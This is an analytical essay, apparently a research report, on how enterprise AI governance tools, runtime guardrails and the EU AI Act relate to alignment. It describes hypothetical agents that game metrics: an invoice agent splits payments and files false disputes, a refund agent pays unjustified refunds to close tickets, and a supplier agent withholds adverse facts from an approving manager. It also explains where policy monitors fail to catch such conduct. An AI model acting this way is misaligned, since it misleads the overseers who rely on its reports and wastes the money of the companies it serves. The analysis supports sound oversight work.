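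This matters because vendors build what buyers and analysts score. To qualify under the November definition, a company needs an inventory, an audit trail, an approval workflow and the other mandatory features. It doesn't need to examine what goal a model has learned, and a company with a good method for doing so would still need the required features. Gartner openly describes this as a market for compliance software, so the list could mislead only a buyer who brought the idea of alignment from somewhere else.

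### When misalignment is a policy violation

Gartner's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* predicts that through 2028, internal violations of company policy, rather than malicious attacks, will cause "at least 80% of unauthorized AI agent transactions". The violations concern "information oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behavior". Many vendors repeat this prediction, and the wording quoted here comes from Silverfort's download page for the report.

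Proofpoint's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide for AI Trust, Risk and Security Management* quotes an almost identical prediction from an earlier guide. That prediction ran through 2026 and counted all unauthorised AI transactions instead of only those by agents. Gartner moved the deadline by two years and changed what it was counting but kept the 80%, which suggests the figure is a rule of thumb more than a measurement.

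The prediction is also partly true by definition. A transaction is unauthorised if some rule or permission doesn't allow it. If no attacker caused it, then somebody or something inside the company broke the rule. So the prediction means that attackers will cause no more than a fifth of unauthorised transactions. This could help a security chief decide how much of the budget to spend on stopping attackers, but it provides very little information about how AI systems behave.

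Gartner's prediction doesn't separate violations by people from violations by AI agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 unauthorised transactions in a year and 800 of them are internal violations. Careless employees might be responsible for 790 of those and misguided agents for 10, or the other way round, and the prediction would be equally correct. In the first case the company should train its staff, and in the second it should probably stop using the agents until it understands them.

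Gartner's total also leaves out the invoice agent's first split of the £30,000 payment, which isn't unauthorised because no rule forbids splitting. Once a manager notices and adds a rule, each attempt to split a payment is a violation, and the company's figures get worse although the agent hasn't changed. The guardrail blocks the attempts, and the security team closes the incidents.

But if the agent has learned to shrink the backlog by any available means, the rule blocks only one of them. The agent might start marking difficult invoices as "disputed", which takes them out of the queue, and it would appear fixed until someone wrote a rule against that too. A researcher would treat the splitting and the false disputes as two symptoms of one fault, but a list of policy violations would include only the splitting.

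The classification has some merit. It draws attention to trouble the AI itself can cause with no attacker involved, when many security teams would otherwise think mainly about attackers. Companies can also count violations, assign them to someone and fix them. If a thousand small incidents all involve the same agent, a careful investigator could trace them to a common cause, but problems arise when a company treats the violation itself as the cause.

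The vendor AgilePoint's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* restates Gartner's class as "internal policy failures" and reintroduces the word "misaligned", giving "misaligned agent behavior" as an example where Gartner wrote "misguided". Gartner's term "violations" implied that somebody had a policy and something broke it. If misaligned behaviour is instead a failure of policy, the obvious remedy is a better policy, which governance software helps a company write and enforce.

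Forrester's *Gone Rogue?*, written for the same kind of reader, by contrast describes misalignment as something a model does, such as reasoning that it must avoid shutdown to finish a task.

### Two forecasts for the same year

Gartner has published two figures for 2026 spending that sound as if they measure the same thing. One is from Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), released in February, and the other is from a forecast for "securing AI" that Gartner (2026) released in August.

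| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | "AI governance" | $492 million | More than $1 billion by 2030 |
| August | "AI governance platforms" | $275 million | $462 million in 2027 |

The February figure is almost 80% higher, and Gartner doesn't explain the gap in either release. The most likely reason is that the February figure covers more, since "AI governance" could include consulting and other software as well as platforms. The August forecast also has separate lines for AI usage control ($433 million) and AI gateways ($251 million), and some of those products might have counted as governance in February. But the February headline uses the billion-dollar figure for "AI governance platforms", so Gartner didn't consistently distinguish the two labels. It may instead have lowered its forecast.

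The growth rates don't match either. To get from $492 million to $1 billion in four years, spending would have to grow by about 19% a year. In the August forecast, spending on platforms grows by 68% in 2027 alone, and at that pace it would pass $1 billion in 2029. "More than $1 billion" allows for faster growth, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but adding them together or treating them as a single trend would be a mistake.

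Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents have also changed. In June 2025, Gartner expected them to make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. According to the wiki, the Market Guide puts the share at 6% or more, worth over $3 billion a year. $3 billion is about 6% of the $52.6 billion that MarketsandMarkets, another research firm, expects companies to spend on AI agents in 2030. AgilePoint says the guardian agent market is growing by 46% a year, but that appears to be MarketsandMarkets' growth rate for AI agents in general.

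These sums are small by the standards of the AI industry, and the reason for the spending is probably more informative than the totals. In the February release, Gartner attributes the demand to regulation, which it expects to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. It advises buyers to look for an inventory, support for laws and standards, and "audit-ready documentation". If regulation is why companies are buying, most of them want to show a regulator that they followed the rules, and the products are designed to help them do that.

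### What buyers think they have bought

There is little evidence that companies buy policy compliance in the belief that they are getting alignment in the research sense, though it would be a serious problem if they did. Gartner's published survey results are the closest available evidence, but they cover other questions.

In April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance in place for AI agents. Most organisations therefore don't seem complacent, but most of the other 87% may not have bought a governance product yet, so the figure doesn't show what satisfied customers believe. It also doesn't show what the 13% think the "right" governance would achieve.

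Gartner also surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Those that had deployed AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance. Gartner didn't say in the release how it measured effectiveness or how common it was. The ratio would be 3.4 if 17% of organisations with a platform were highly effective and 5% of those without, or if the shares were 85% and 25%. Organisations that buy such a platform probably also have larger governance teams and more interested executives, which could account for much of the difference. A company's governance can also be highly effective, in the sense that it knows what AI it has and who approved it, without the company knowing anything about what its models have learned to pursue.

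Buyers have few customer reviews to consult. Peer Insights listed 54 AI governance products in 2026. The most reviewed, Microsoft Purview, had 11 ratings, and the next had seven. Many of the others had one or none.

Vendors' accounts of their customers suggest that buyers know they are buying compliance software, although the vendors have an interest in presenting customers as asking for what they sell. Holistic AI reports that its customers ask whether a platform can keep up with the speed at which they deploy AI, handle autonomous agents, and survive the next round of regulation. Burt at LuminosAI described some buyers as interested mainly in not getting sued.

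Buyers are more likely to misunderstand guardian agents. A buyer who has read that these products will shut down rogue AI, and then sees a feature called "agent alignment" on a checklist, could reasonably conclude that the product addresses the problem researchers have warned about. Executives who approve a purchase from a summary are probably the most likely to make this mistake. The engineers who install the product will soon find out that they have to write the goals and policies themselves.

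Gartner has given those executives reasons for caution. The Market Guide, as quoted in Orchid's article, says that deployments of guardian agents are "mainly prototypes or pilots" and that some advanced organisations are using early versions. The Critical Capabilities report warns that although most vendors call their products AI governance platforms, "few products meet the comprehensive needs of enterprise-level AI governance leaders". In Sydney, McMullen called the idea of a complete, ready-made AI governance platform a "fantasy" and advised companies to piece together separate controls instead. Gartner (2026) warned in May that companies that govern all their agents in the same way will see agents fail, and that autonomous agents can act too fast for people to oversee.

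These warnings are mostly about immature products. A buyer could heed them, wait two years, and buy a mature platform with an excellent score on all 13 capabilities. That platform would be a much better compliance product, but the buyer would still need another way to find out what its agents do when no rule applies.

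## Microsoft's runtime enforcement and what a policy check can see

Microsoft sells Foundry, a platform for building and running AI agents, along with software for governing them. It has also published much of the code that checks an agent's actions, as well as a list of what that code misses. This makes Microsoft a good case for studying runtime enforcement, which means applying policy checks while a system is working. Microsoft's posts mostly call the result governance, safety or compliance, and seldom alignment, but the mechanism is much like that of the guardian agents Gartner describes.

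### Four functions and a "constitutional" layer

InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes the four functions of an architecture Microsoft outlined in August 2026: policy, control, visibility and proof. Suppose a company doesn't want its agents to email customer records to outsiders. Policy means writing that rule down and deciding how serious a breach would be. Control means turning the rule into something software can apply, such as a block on outside addresses. Visibility means recording what the agents do, and proof means turning those records into evidence for an auditor or someone investigating a leak.

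The architecture covers nine areas, including security, identity, data and "model governance". In a Foundry post of 18 November, Microsoft uses "model governance" to mean deciding which model should handle each request, though the phrase could suggest dealing with a model's tendencies.

That post, Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, divides governance into four layers. Besides model governance, there is knowledge governance (what information an agent may use and trust), decision governance (what the agent decided and did, and whether anyone can audit it) and "constitutional governance" (the principles an agent must obey "regardless of what a user asks it to do"). For a human resources agent, these principles might include protecting employees' personal information and connecting only to approved systems.

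Microsoft describes a layer "around the agent", though "constitutional" suggests principles that the agent has absorbed. In Foundry, a company builds this layer from guardrails, which are named sets of controls. Each control specifies a risk to detect, where to look for it and what to do about it. A control can check four places: the user's message, the agent's request to use a tool (another piece of software, such as a payroll database), the data the tool returns, and the agent's final reply. If an employee tells the agent to ignore company policy and fetch a colleague's salary, a guardrail could catch this at any of the four, even if the model itself would hand over the salary.

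Developers often write rules into the system message, as AI21's customers can. The model usually follows them, but nothing forces it to, which is a good reason to put the rules outside the model. As Microsoft points out in announcing its Agent Control Specification, an open format for policy checks, instructions in the system message reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's messages and any documents it retrieves, some of which an attacker may have written.

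At the end of Microsoft's tutorial, the developer runs one prompt that the guardrail should allow and one that it should block. Microsoft says this demonstrates that the policy is "actually being enforced", but the test shows this only for those two prompts.

### One action from request to review

Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, published the same day, explains how Foundry's guardrails, tests and compliance dashboard fit together. In one of the post's examples, Microsoft imagines an insurance agent that handles a policyholder's request to change a beneficiary, the person who receives the payout. The company might require proof of the customer's identity, and might also want a person to look at the request if somebody seems to be putting pressure on the customer. With a few invented details, and following the Agent Control Specification, the request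 would go roughly like this:

1. **Request.** A customer asks to replace her brother with her new carer. Software can check this message before the model sees it.
2. **Proposed action.** The model produces a tool call, a structured instruction to change the beneficiary on her policy. Nothing has changed yet, because a separate program has to carry out the instruction, and that program can pause.
3. **Context.** The program assembles a "snapshot" of whatever the policy might need to know, such as who is asking, which tools the agent has already used and whether anyone has approved the change.
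4. **Evidence.** Other software can add findings. Here, a second AI model reads the conversation and reports possible coercion.
5. **Policy lookup and decision.** A policy engine applies the company's rules to the action, the snapshot and the evidence. It returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. If the customer hasn't proved her identity, the verdict is deny. If she has, the report of coercion makes it escalate.
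6. **Log entry.** The program records the attempted change and the verdict.
7. **Human review.** A member of staff looks at the request, perhaps phones the customer, and approves or refuses the change.

This is a sensible design, and the rules add almost no delay. Microsoft says evaluating a fixed rule takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, though a second model reading a conversation would presumably take much longer.

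The log is also better protected than an ordinary file. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes the records in the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's free software for checking agents, as a cryptographic chain. Altering an old entry breaks its mathematical link with the entries that follow, so an auditor can detect the change. The toolkit can also reconstruct the history of a decision and score how complete the reconstruction is.

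Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an undated page in the toolkit's documentation, warns that the log records attempts, not outcomes. If a website responds successfully to an agent but returns stale data, the log shows an allowed action that ran. Binko (2026), in *The Model Isn't the Boss*, a Microsoft post about an imaginary housing organisation, makes the same distinction: "Permission is not execution". An authorised repair booking can time out, or the contractor's system can reject it. Binko therefore wants the record to include what happened after authorisation and any evidence that somebody finished the repair.

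Human review has a different weakness because the reviewer may depend on the agent for information. In an example from Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an agent must get a manager's approval before choosing a supplier. It reports that its preferred supplier is cheapest, delivers fastest and already works with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, so every step has worked and the log contains a human approval. To catch the omissions, the manager would need information from another source.

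### Fixed rules and model judgements

The insurance example combines two different kinds of check. A few lines of code can look up in a database whether the customer has passed an identity check. Another model has to judge from the text whether someone is pressuring her, because that requires interpretation.

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An early example from Microsoft makes an agent read-only and limits it to 100 tool calls a minute. Microsoft says companies can also use Foundry to restrict which models, tools and network destinations their agents use, and to set spending budgets that either raise an alert or block further use. People can read such rules and predict what they will do.

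Administrators still have to check that the rules are enforced. Azure Policy, which Foundry uses for many of these restrictions, has an "Audit" setting that flags forbidden configurations without preventing them. Its "Deny" setting blocks new ones but leaves existing ones in place until someone fixes them. The dashboard may count an agent as compliant because it uses an approved model and has the required guardrails, but these settings don't show how the agent behaves.

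Many company policies don't fit into fixed rules. "Don't promise investment returns" is clear enough to an employee, but a customer service agent could break it in thousands of ways. Gillin (2026), in *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*, reports on ZeroDrift, a startup that sells model judgements for such policies. Its small language model reads a company's policy documents and extracts rules, and the customer decides which ones to enforce. Before an agent's message goes out, the developer's software sends it to ZeroDrift, where a model trained on examples labelled by lawyers checks it for violations. The model can propose a compliant rewrite, recommend blocking the message or send it to a person. Each check costs one cent.

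This is convenient, but it means a model can misread either the policy document or the message. Customers can inspect the extracted rules, which helps with policy misreadings. Gillin gives no error rates for misread messages.

Rules from different sources can also conflict. Virtue AI's PolicyGuard, a similar product, applies the strictest rule by default, its chief executive told Computer Weekly (*Virtue AI PolicyGuard stacks custom AI guardrails with compliance frameworks*). This is safe in one sense, but if a company adds enough rulebooks, its agents may be able to answer very little.

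The word "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, obscures the difference between fixed rules and judgements. In June, Microsoft (2026) described the Agent Control Specification as enabling "deterministic control logic", and included judgements by language models under that heading. The company could defend this by saying that the rule is fixed even if the evidence it uses varies. "Escalate if the judge reports coercion" always gives the same verdict for the same report. But the report comes from a model that may misunderstand a frightened customer, and the verdict will then be based on that mistake.

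### What it means for a run to comply

Let *A* be the set of actions an agent could take and *C* the set of contexts in which it could take them. A policy is a function *P* that maps each pair (*a*, *c*) to one of three verdicts: allow, deny or escalate. (Microsoft's "warn" is a version of allow.) A run is the list of actions an agent took, each with its context:

(*a*₁, *c*₁), (*a*₂, *c*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *c*ₙ)

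The run complies if the policy denies none of these actions, that is, if *P*(*a*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) ≠ deny for every *i* from 1 to *n*. A person should also approve any escalated action before the agent takes it.

An agent that tries fifty times to send itself the company's money has still complied under this definition if a guardrail blocks every payment, because it never took a denied action. If the guardrail checks every action and never makes a mistake, every run complies, whichever model is inside. Perfect compliance is then evidence only about the guardrail, not the model. The blocked attempts are much more informative, and a company that wants to learn about its agent should read those first.

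Compliance also depends on how much the policy denies. If *P* allows everything, every run complies. Microsoft's limitations page describes how this can happen by accident. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, the default verdict is allow, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a stricter mode that denies everything the company hasn't explicitly permitted.

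Alignment in the research sense concerns what a system would do if nothing stopped it. The claim is that people would endorse its actions across the contexts it might meet, including ones that nobody has seen and ones where nobody is checking. Compliance is a weaker claim, because it covers only the contexts in the log and requires only that no rule forbids the action.

A log alone cannot settle such a claim, because two systems can act identically in every recorded context and differently in the next one, as in the CoinRun example.

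Statistics can help a little in estimating how often an agent attempts violations. Suppose its last 10,000 conversations were a random sample of all the conversations it will ever have, and it didn't attempt a violation in any of them. If it attempted violations in a fraction *p* of all its conversations, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the company could be fairly confident that the agent attempts violations in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000.

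That is useful for a chatbot whose work hardly changes. But the calculation assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones, which fails if the company gives the agent a new tool or the agent acts differently when it can tell that someone is checking. The statistics are therefore least reliable in the kinds of situations that alignment researchers worry about most.

### 400 refunds of $60

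Microsoft's post on compliance begins, "An AI agent can perform perfectly and still violate your organization's policies". An agent can also follow every policy and still do its job badly. Suppose a shop trains a customer service agent by rewarding it for each support ticket it closes. The agent may pay refunds of up to $100 and must send larger ones to a manager. Customers who get money tend to stop complaining, so the agent learns that refunds close tickets.

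In one month the agent pays 1,000 refunds of $60. The shop owed 600 of them. The other 400 went to customers who had asked where their parcel was or had been rude. The shop loses 400 × $60 = $24,000, but there are no violations, because *P*("refund $60", *c*) is "allow" every time. If another agent tries to pay a $101 refund that the shop does owe, it triggers an escalation, so a manager comparing the two logs would probably worry about that agent instead of the one that lost $24,000.

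If the policy check receives only the amount, the customer and the ticket number, it can't tell an unjustified $60 refund from a justified one, because the same input must produce the same output. The shop could add more context, such as the courier's records, so that a rule could deny refunds for parcels that arrived on time. But no database records whether a vase arrived cracked, so for many refunds the shop would have to trust the customer, or the agent's account of what the customer said.

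Several other remedies that Microsoft and Forrester describe would help less than they might seem to:

- **Declared plans.** In Siddique's post, an agent can declare its planned actions, get approval for them and then have each one checked against the plan. The refund agent could declare "refund $60 and close the ticket", and do precisely that.
- **One payment per invoice.** Forrester describes a way to stop agents from splitting a large payment into several small ones, by tying payments to an invoice and letting only one go through. The 400 refunds belong to 400 different tickets.
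- **Limits on totals.** Siddique describes limits that add up activity across agents. In his example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, and their total of 105 exceeds a shared limit of 100, so the software slows them down. The shop could count refund dollars in a similar way. With a monthly cap of $36,000, the agent would have to stop after 600 refunds. If 40% of those were unjustified, the shop would lose $14,400 instead of $24,000, but 240 customers with honest claims would also have to wait.

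The limit on totals at least caps the loss. A cheaper remedy is to have someone pick ten refunds at random and check whether the shop owed the money. With 40% of refunds unjustified, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. The sample works because the reviewer checks whether the customer deserved a refund, which the policy doesn't test.

Microsoft is open about much of this. It notes on its limitations page that the toolkit doesn't connect individually allowed actions into a sequence. An agent allowed to read the customer database and post in the company's chat system can therefore post the customer list in a public channel. Microsoft was working on policies for whole sequences when it wrote the page. These would help with the customer list, where the combination is plainly wrong, but less with refunds, because a thousand refunds in a month isn't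 suspicious for a busy shop.

The toolkit can also enforce policies during training, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) promises "zero policy violations during reinforcement learning training". If the shop had trained its agent this way, refunds above $100 would have failed and refunds of $60 would have closed tickets. The agent could have learned its costly habit of closing tickets with refunds without a single violation, and it would have learned the limit from the refunds that failed.

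### 95 violations in 10,094 alarms

The shop could instead use another model to judge whether each refund looks justified. Such checks make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions and 100 of them break policy. Suppose also that the check catches 95% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of acceptable actions. Many buyers would be pleased with those rates.

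| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks policy | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Doesn't break policy | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | **10,094** | **989,906** | **1,000,000** |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If the company blocks every action that raises one, it blocks 9,999 acceptable actions to stop 95 bad ones. If people review those actions instead, at two minutes each, the work takes about 336 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs roughly $13,500, more than the $10,000 ZeroDrift would charge for a million checks. A reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless actions in a row is also likely to approve the next one without much thought.

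The log records the five missed violations as allowed actions. So when a model applies the policy, the log shows compliance with the model's interpretation of the rules, which isn't always what the people who wrote them meant.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, a hundredth of the current rate. The company could also send the 10,094 alarms to a second check that is just as accurate. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, about 90 real violations and 100 false alarms would remain, which one person could review in a day. But two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

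The same check would do far better where violations are common. If 10% of the million actions broke policy, it would raise 95,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be real. Model judgements therefore suit frequent problems whose false alarms do little harm much better than they suit rare and serious misconduct. A marketing agent that keeps exaggerating is a good candidate, since a wrongly blocked advertisement only needs rewriting.

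Microsoft's testing tools measure one of these problems, the refusal of legitimate requests. Its Safety Rubric Evaluators turn a written policy into lists of allowed and disallowed behaviour, then score separately whether an agent did something forbidden and whether it refused something legitimate. Microsoft notes that the easiest way to eliminate unsafe answers is to refuse every doubtful request. A single combined score would hide this. The filter that Choi and colleagues put in front of GPT-5 would have done well on the first score and badly on the second.

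### Limits that don't depend on a model's aims

A simpler option is to take away the agent's permission to pay refunds. The agent could still recommend them, and its training might still lead it to recommend far too many, but a separate program or a member of staff would have to pay. This works whether the model is honest, badly trained or under an attacker's influence, and it would still work if the shop replaced the model.

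The guarantee applies even in contexts that nobody has seen, which a clean log can't cover, because it comes from the program that controls payments and doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. But it covers only the actions that the program denies, and only if every payment goes through that program. For example, Microsoft says the controls in its AI Gateway, which manages traffic to models and tools, apply only to traffic routed through it.

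Binko's housing organisation follows this principle, which he sums up as "AI reasons; authorized services act". For example, a tenant sends a photo of water marks under a sink, and a model suggests the likely fault and the parts needed. A fixed rule then determines whether the suggestion is specific enough to justify a booking. Payment requires approval through the finance system, and the model can't give that approval. The model can still misdiagnose the fault, and a contractor may arrive with the wrong parts, but the model can't pay the contractor for a repair that never happened.

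Limits also let a company calculate its worst case in advance. If an agent can pay at most 20 refunds a day, of at most $100 each, the company can't lose more than $2,000 a day in refunds. It can decide whether it could bear that loss without judging what the agent has learned to pursue. It can't make a comparable calculation for an agent that relies on training alone to behave well.

Microsoft's comparison with operating systems supports the same point. An operating system runs many untrusted programs and prevents them from reading one another's memory. It can do this without any information about what each program is for. Companies have relied on this arrangement for decades, and Microsoft is right that agents need something like it. Christiano would call this containment, not alignment, but a company that can't verify a model's aims has good reason to use it.

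The comparison is imperfect because a spreadsheet program that can't open a file normally reports an error, whereas an agent may look for another way to finish its task. Determined attackers and capable agents can sometimes defeat runtime checks. Microsoft concedes that "no security layer is a silver bullet", and recommends combining its toolkit with content filters, checking actions in the application and isolating the machines that agents run on.

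Enthusiastic claims about the toolkit can go further than that advice. According to Cloud Wars, a trade publication, Microsoft presented enforcement as making an agent "incapable of misbehaving" rather than just asking it to behave. That is true of payments an agent has no permission to make, but the refund agent had permission to make all 400 of its bad payments.

Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. Forrester discusses products that take planning away from the agent and hand it one approved step at a time, and calls what remains "a glorified function call". Companies buy agents largely because nobody has to script every step. They can keep some of that benefit by matching the limits to the damage an action could do. An agent that drafts replies can have a lot of freedom if a person reads them before they go out, but an agent probably shouldn't be able to delete a customer's account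 on its own.

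## What EU law asks for, and whether compliance products shape it

According to *AI governance tools* (Shinners, 2026), a buyer's guide from the governance vendor Modulos, every vendor now claims to offer compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "alignment" in roughly the researchers' sense, and the related duties fall on the few companies that train the largest models. Governance products mostly help with other parts of the Act. Vendors are therefore unlikely to have supplied the Act's idea of alignment, though they could still influence how regulators decide whether a company has complied.

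### "Alignment with human intent"

The word "alignment" appears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties by themselves. This one concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). The official text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks, along with deliberate misuse and chemical or biological weapons.

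The recital's mention of control narrows the meaning. A chatbot that quotes last year's refund policy departs from its owner's intent, but nobody has lost control of it. The recital also connects systemic risk with a model's autonomy and its access to tools, which is much closer to what worried Soares and Fallenstein in 2014 than to what governance vendors advertise. But the recital does not specify whose intent counts. The broadband company that wants its chatbot to wear customers down, for example, has a different intent from its customers.

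The binding duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. One of the 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining* would have to train on nearly a quadrillion tokens to reach it. A company that fine-tunes a small model on its own rulebook uses far fewer operations than the threshold.

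In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to that part, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

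CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's appendix describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must also consider a model's "propensities", or what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. The appendix's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, power seeking and resistance to having its goals changed, and much of the list covers the same concerns as Hubinger's and Christiano's work on alignment.

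Under the code, a developer identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before it releases a model, and run lighter tests at set points during development. A developer could follow these steps conscientiously and still be wrong about its model, because nobody has a reliable test for goals that a model hides. The code itself describes finding the best methods as "an evolving challenge". Still, it gives the task to a company that can retrain the model, examine its internals, and test it in situations where the intended goal and the learned goal would lead to different behaviour.

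Jha and colleagues complain that the Act's discussion of auditing refers to alignment without separating its meanings. An auditor checking for demographic bias might compare a model's decisions about thousands of people from different groups, while one checking for self-replication might give the model access to a server and see whether it tries to copy itself. A good result on one test is almost no evidence of a good result on the other. Jha and colleagues worry that officials who oversee outside evaluations could order the wrong kind of audit without noticing.

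They are right about the Act's text, but no article in the Act requires an "alignment audit" as such. The code partly fixes the problem by listing loss of control separately, though it could do more. CSET's example of a propensity is a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, which is mainly a problem of task reliability. A developer could produce impressive results on propensities that dealt mostly with hallucination and bias, and the regulator would then have to notice that the tests for hidden goals were missing or weak.

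### Three companies and one hiring tool

The rest of the Act works differently. Suppose a software firm rents a large model, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a supermarket. The Act treats hiring as high-risk because a bad system could seriously harm people's lives or rights. The software firm is then the "provider" of a high-risk system, even though it didn't train the model, and the supermarket is the "deployer".

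| Company | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the large model | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks including loss of control, report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| The software firm | Risk management, good data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, quality management | From 2 December 2027 |
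| The supermarket | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs | From 2 December 2027 |

The broadband company's chatbot is probably not high-risk. Its supplier must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, a duty that has applied since August 2026.

Governance platforms suit the second and third rows. The Act requires logs, documentation and named people who oversee a system, and a platform with an audit trail and an approval workflow helps a company provide all three. The high-risk duties address a system's behavior through accuracy and robustness requirements, but they don't require anyone to establish the underlying model's goals, which the software firm usually couldn't determine anyway.

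These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk duties for tools like this one had been due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. Data Protection Report (2026) puts the deadline for AI built into regulated products such as machinery later, at 2 August 2028, and says the delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the rules for general-purpose models applying from August 2025.

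The part of the Act that deals with alignment is already in force, but the part that most governance products serve is not yet. Companies still have good reasons to buy early, because it takes time to find out what AI a large company uses, and other laws already apply to much of it. But a buyer who thinks the product is needed because the EU now regulates alignment has confused the duties that deal with alignment with the ones the product helps meet.

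Different officials also enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and any systems that the same developer builds on them, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office has opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report suspected violations by its developer. A governance product might help with alignment here. If the software firm's guardrail kept blocking the same strange action, the log of blocked attempts could be useful evidence for an authority with power over the developer.

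### What EN 18286 covers

The Act states many of its duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, which are listed in The European Files. They include risk management, record keeping, human oversight, robustness and quality management, but not alignment.

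EN 18286, the first of these standards to be finished, covers quality management systems, which are written procedures and responsibilities such as who tests a product, approves a change or handles complaints. According to the official abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. It belongs only in the software firm's row of the table.

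CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable under the Act on 14 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Shinners notes that these parts are Article 17(1), on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a company to draw up technical documentation before selling a system and to keep that documentation up to date. The presumption doesn't extend to accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

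In CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standards bodies announce, "This standard changes everything." The standard will certainly change how companies write procedures, but a company can follow its procedures and still miss a fault in its tool. Suppose the hiring tool has learned to prefer applicants who describe themselves in the style of the people the supermarket hired ten years ago. Article 17 requires the software firm to have test procedures. The firm could follow them perfectly by testing the tool on old applications it had held back, finding that the tool agreed with the old decisions, and filing the result. A quality management system makes it more likely that someone is responsible for looking for such faults and that their manager reads the results, which is worth something, but it can't ensure that they test the tool on good applicants who write differently.

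Further standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging should deal more with the systems themselves, but they too will mostly concern the company that builds a high-risk system.

### How compliance structures can become the law

Vendors could affect what the Act means in practice without having written it. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American employment law. Laws against discrimination were vague about what employers had to do, so employers set up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices, and personnel managers and lawyers recommended the same arrangements to other employers. Courts then began to treat these arrangements as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because part of the law's content comes from the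 organisations that are supposed to obey it.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' compliance structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout, and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

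The last finding is a concern for AI because what a model is trying to do is very hard to observe, while a clean log is easy to read. If the theory carries over, regulators will be most tempted to accept the log on the questions where it provides the least evidence. But the finding is about American judges, who had to decide cases on the evidence the parties brought, whereas the AI Office can ask for access to a model and test it.

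In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), written in the aftermath of the financial crisis, law professor Kenneth Bamberger raised a related worry about software that helps firms manage risk and follow regulations. He argued that programmers end up interpreting the law, that the software hides how uncertain a risk is, that people trust its output too readily, and that its opacity makes it hard for outsiders to check.

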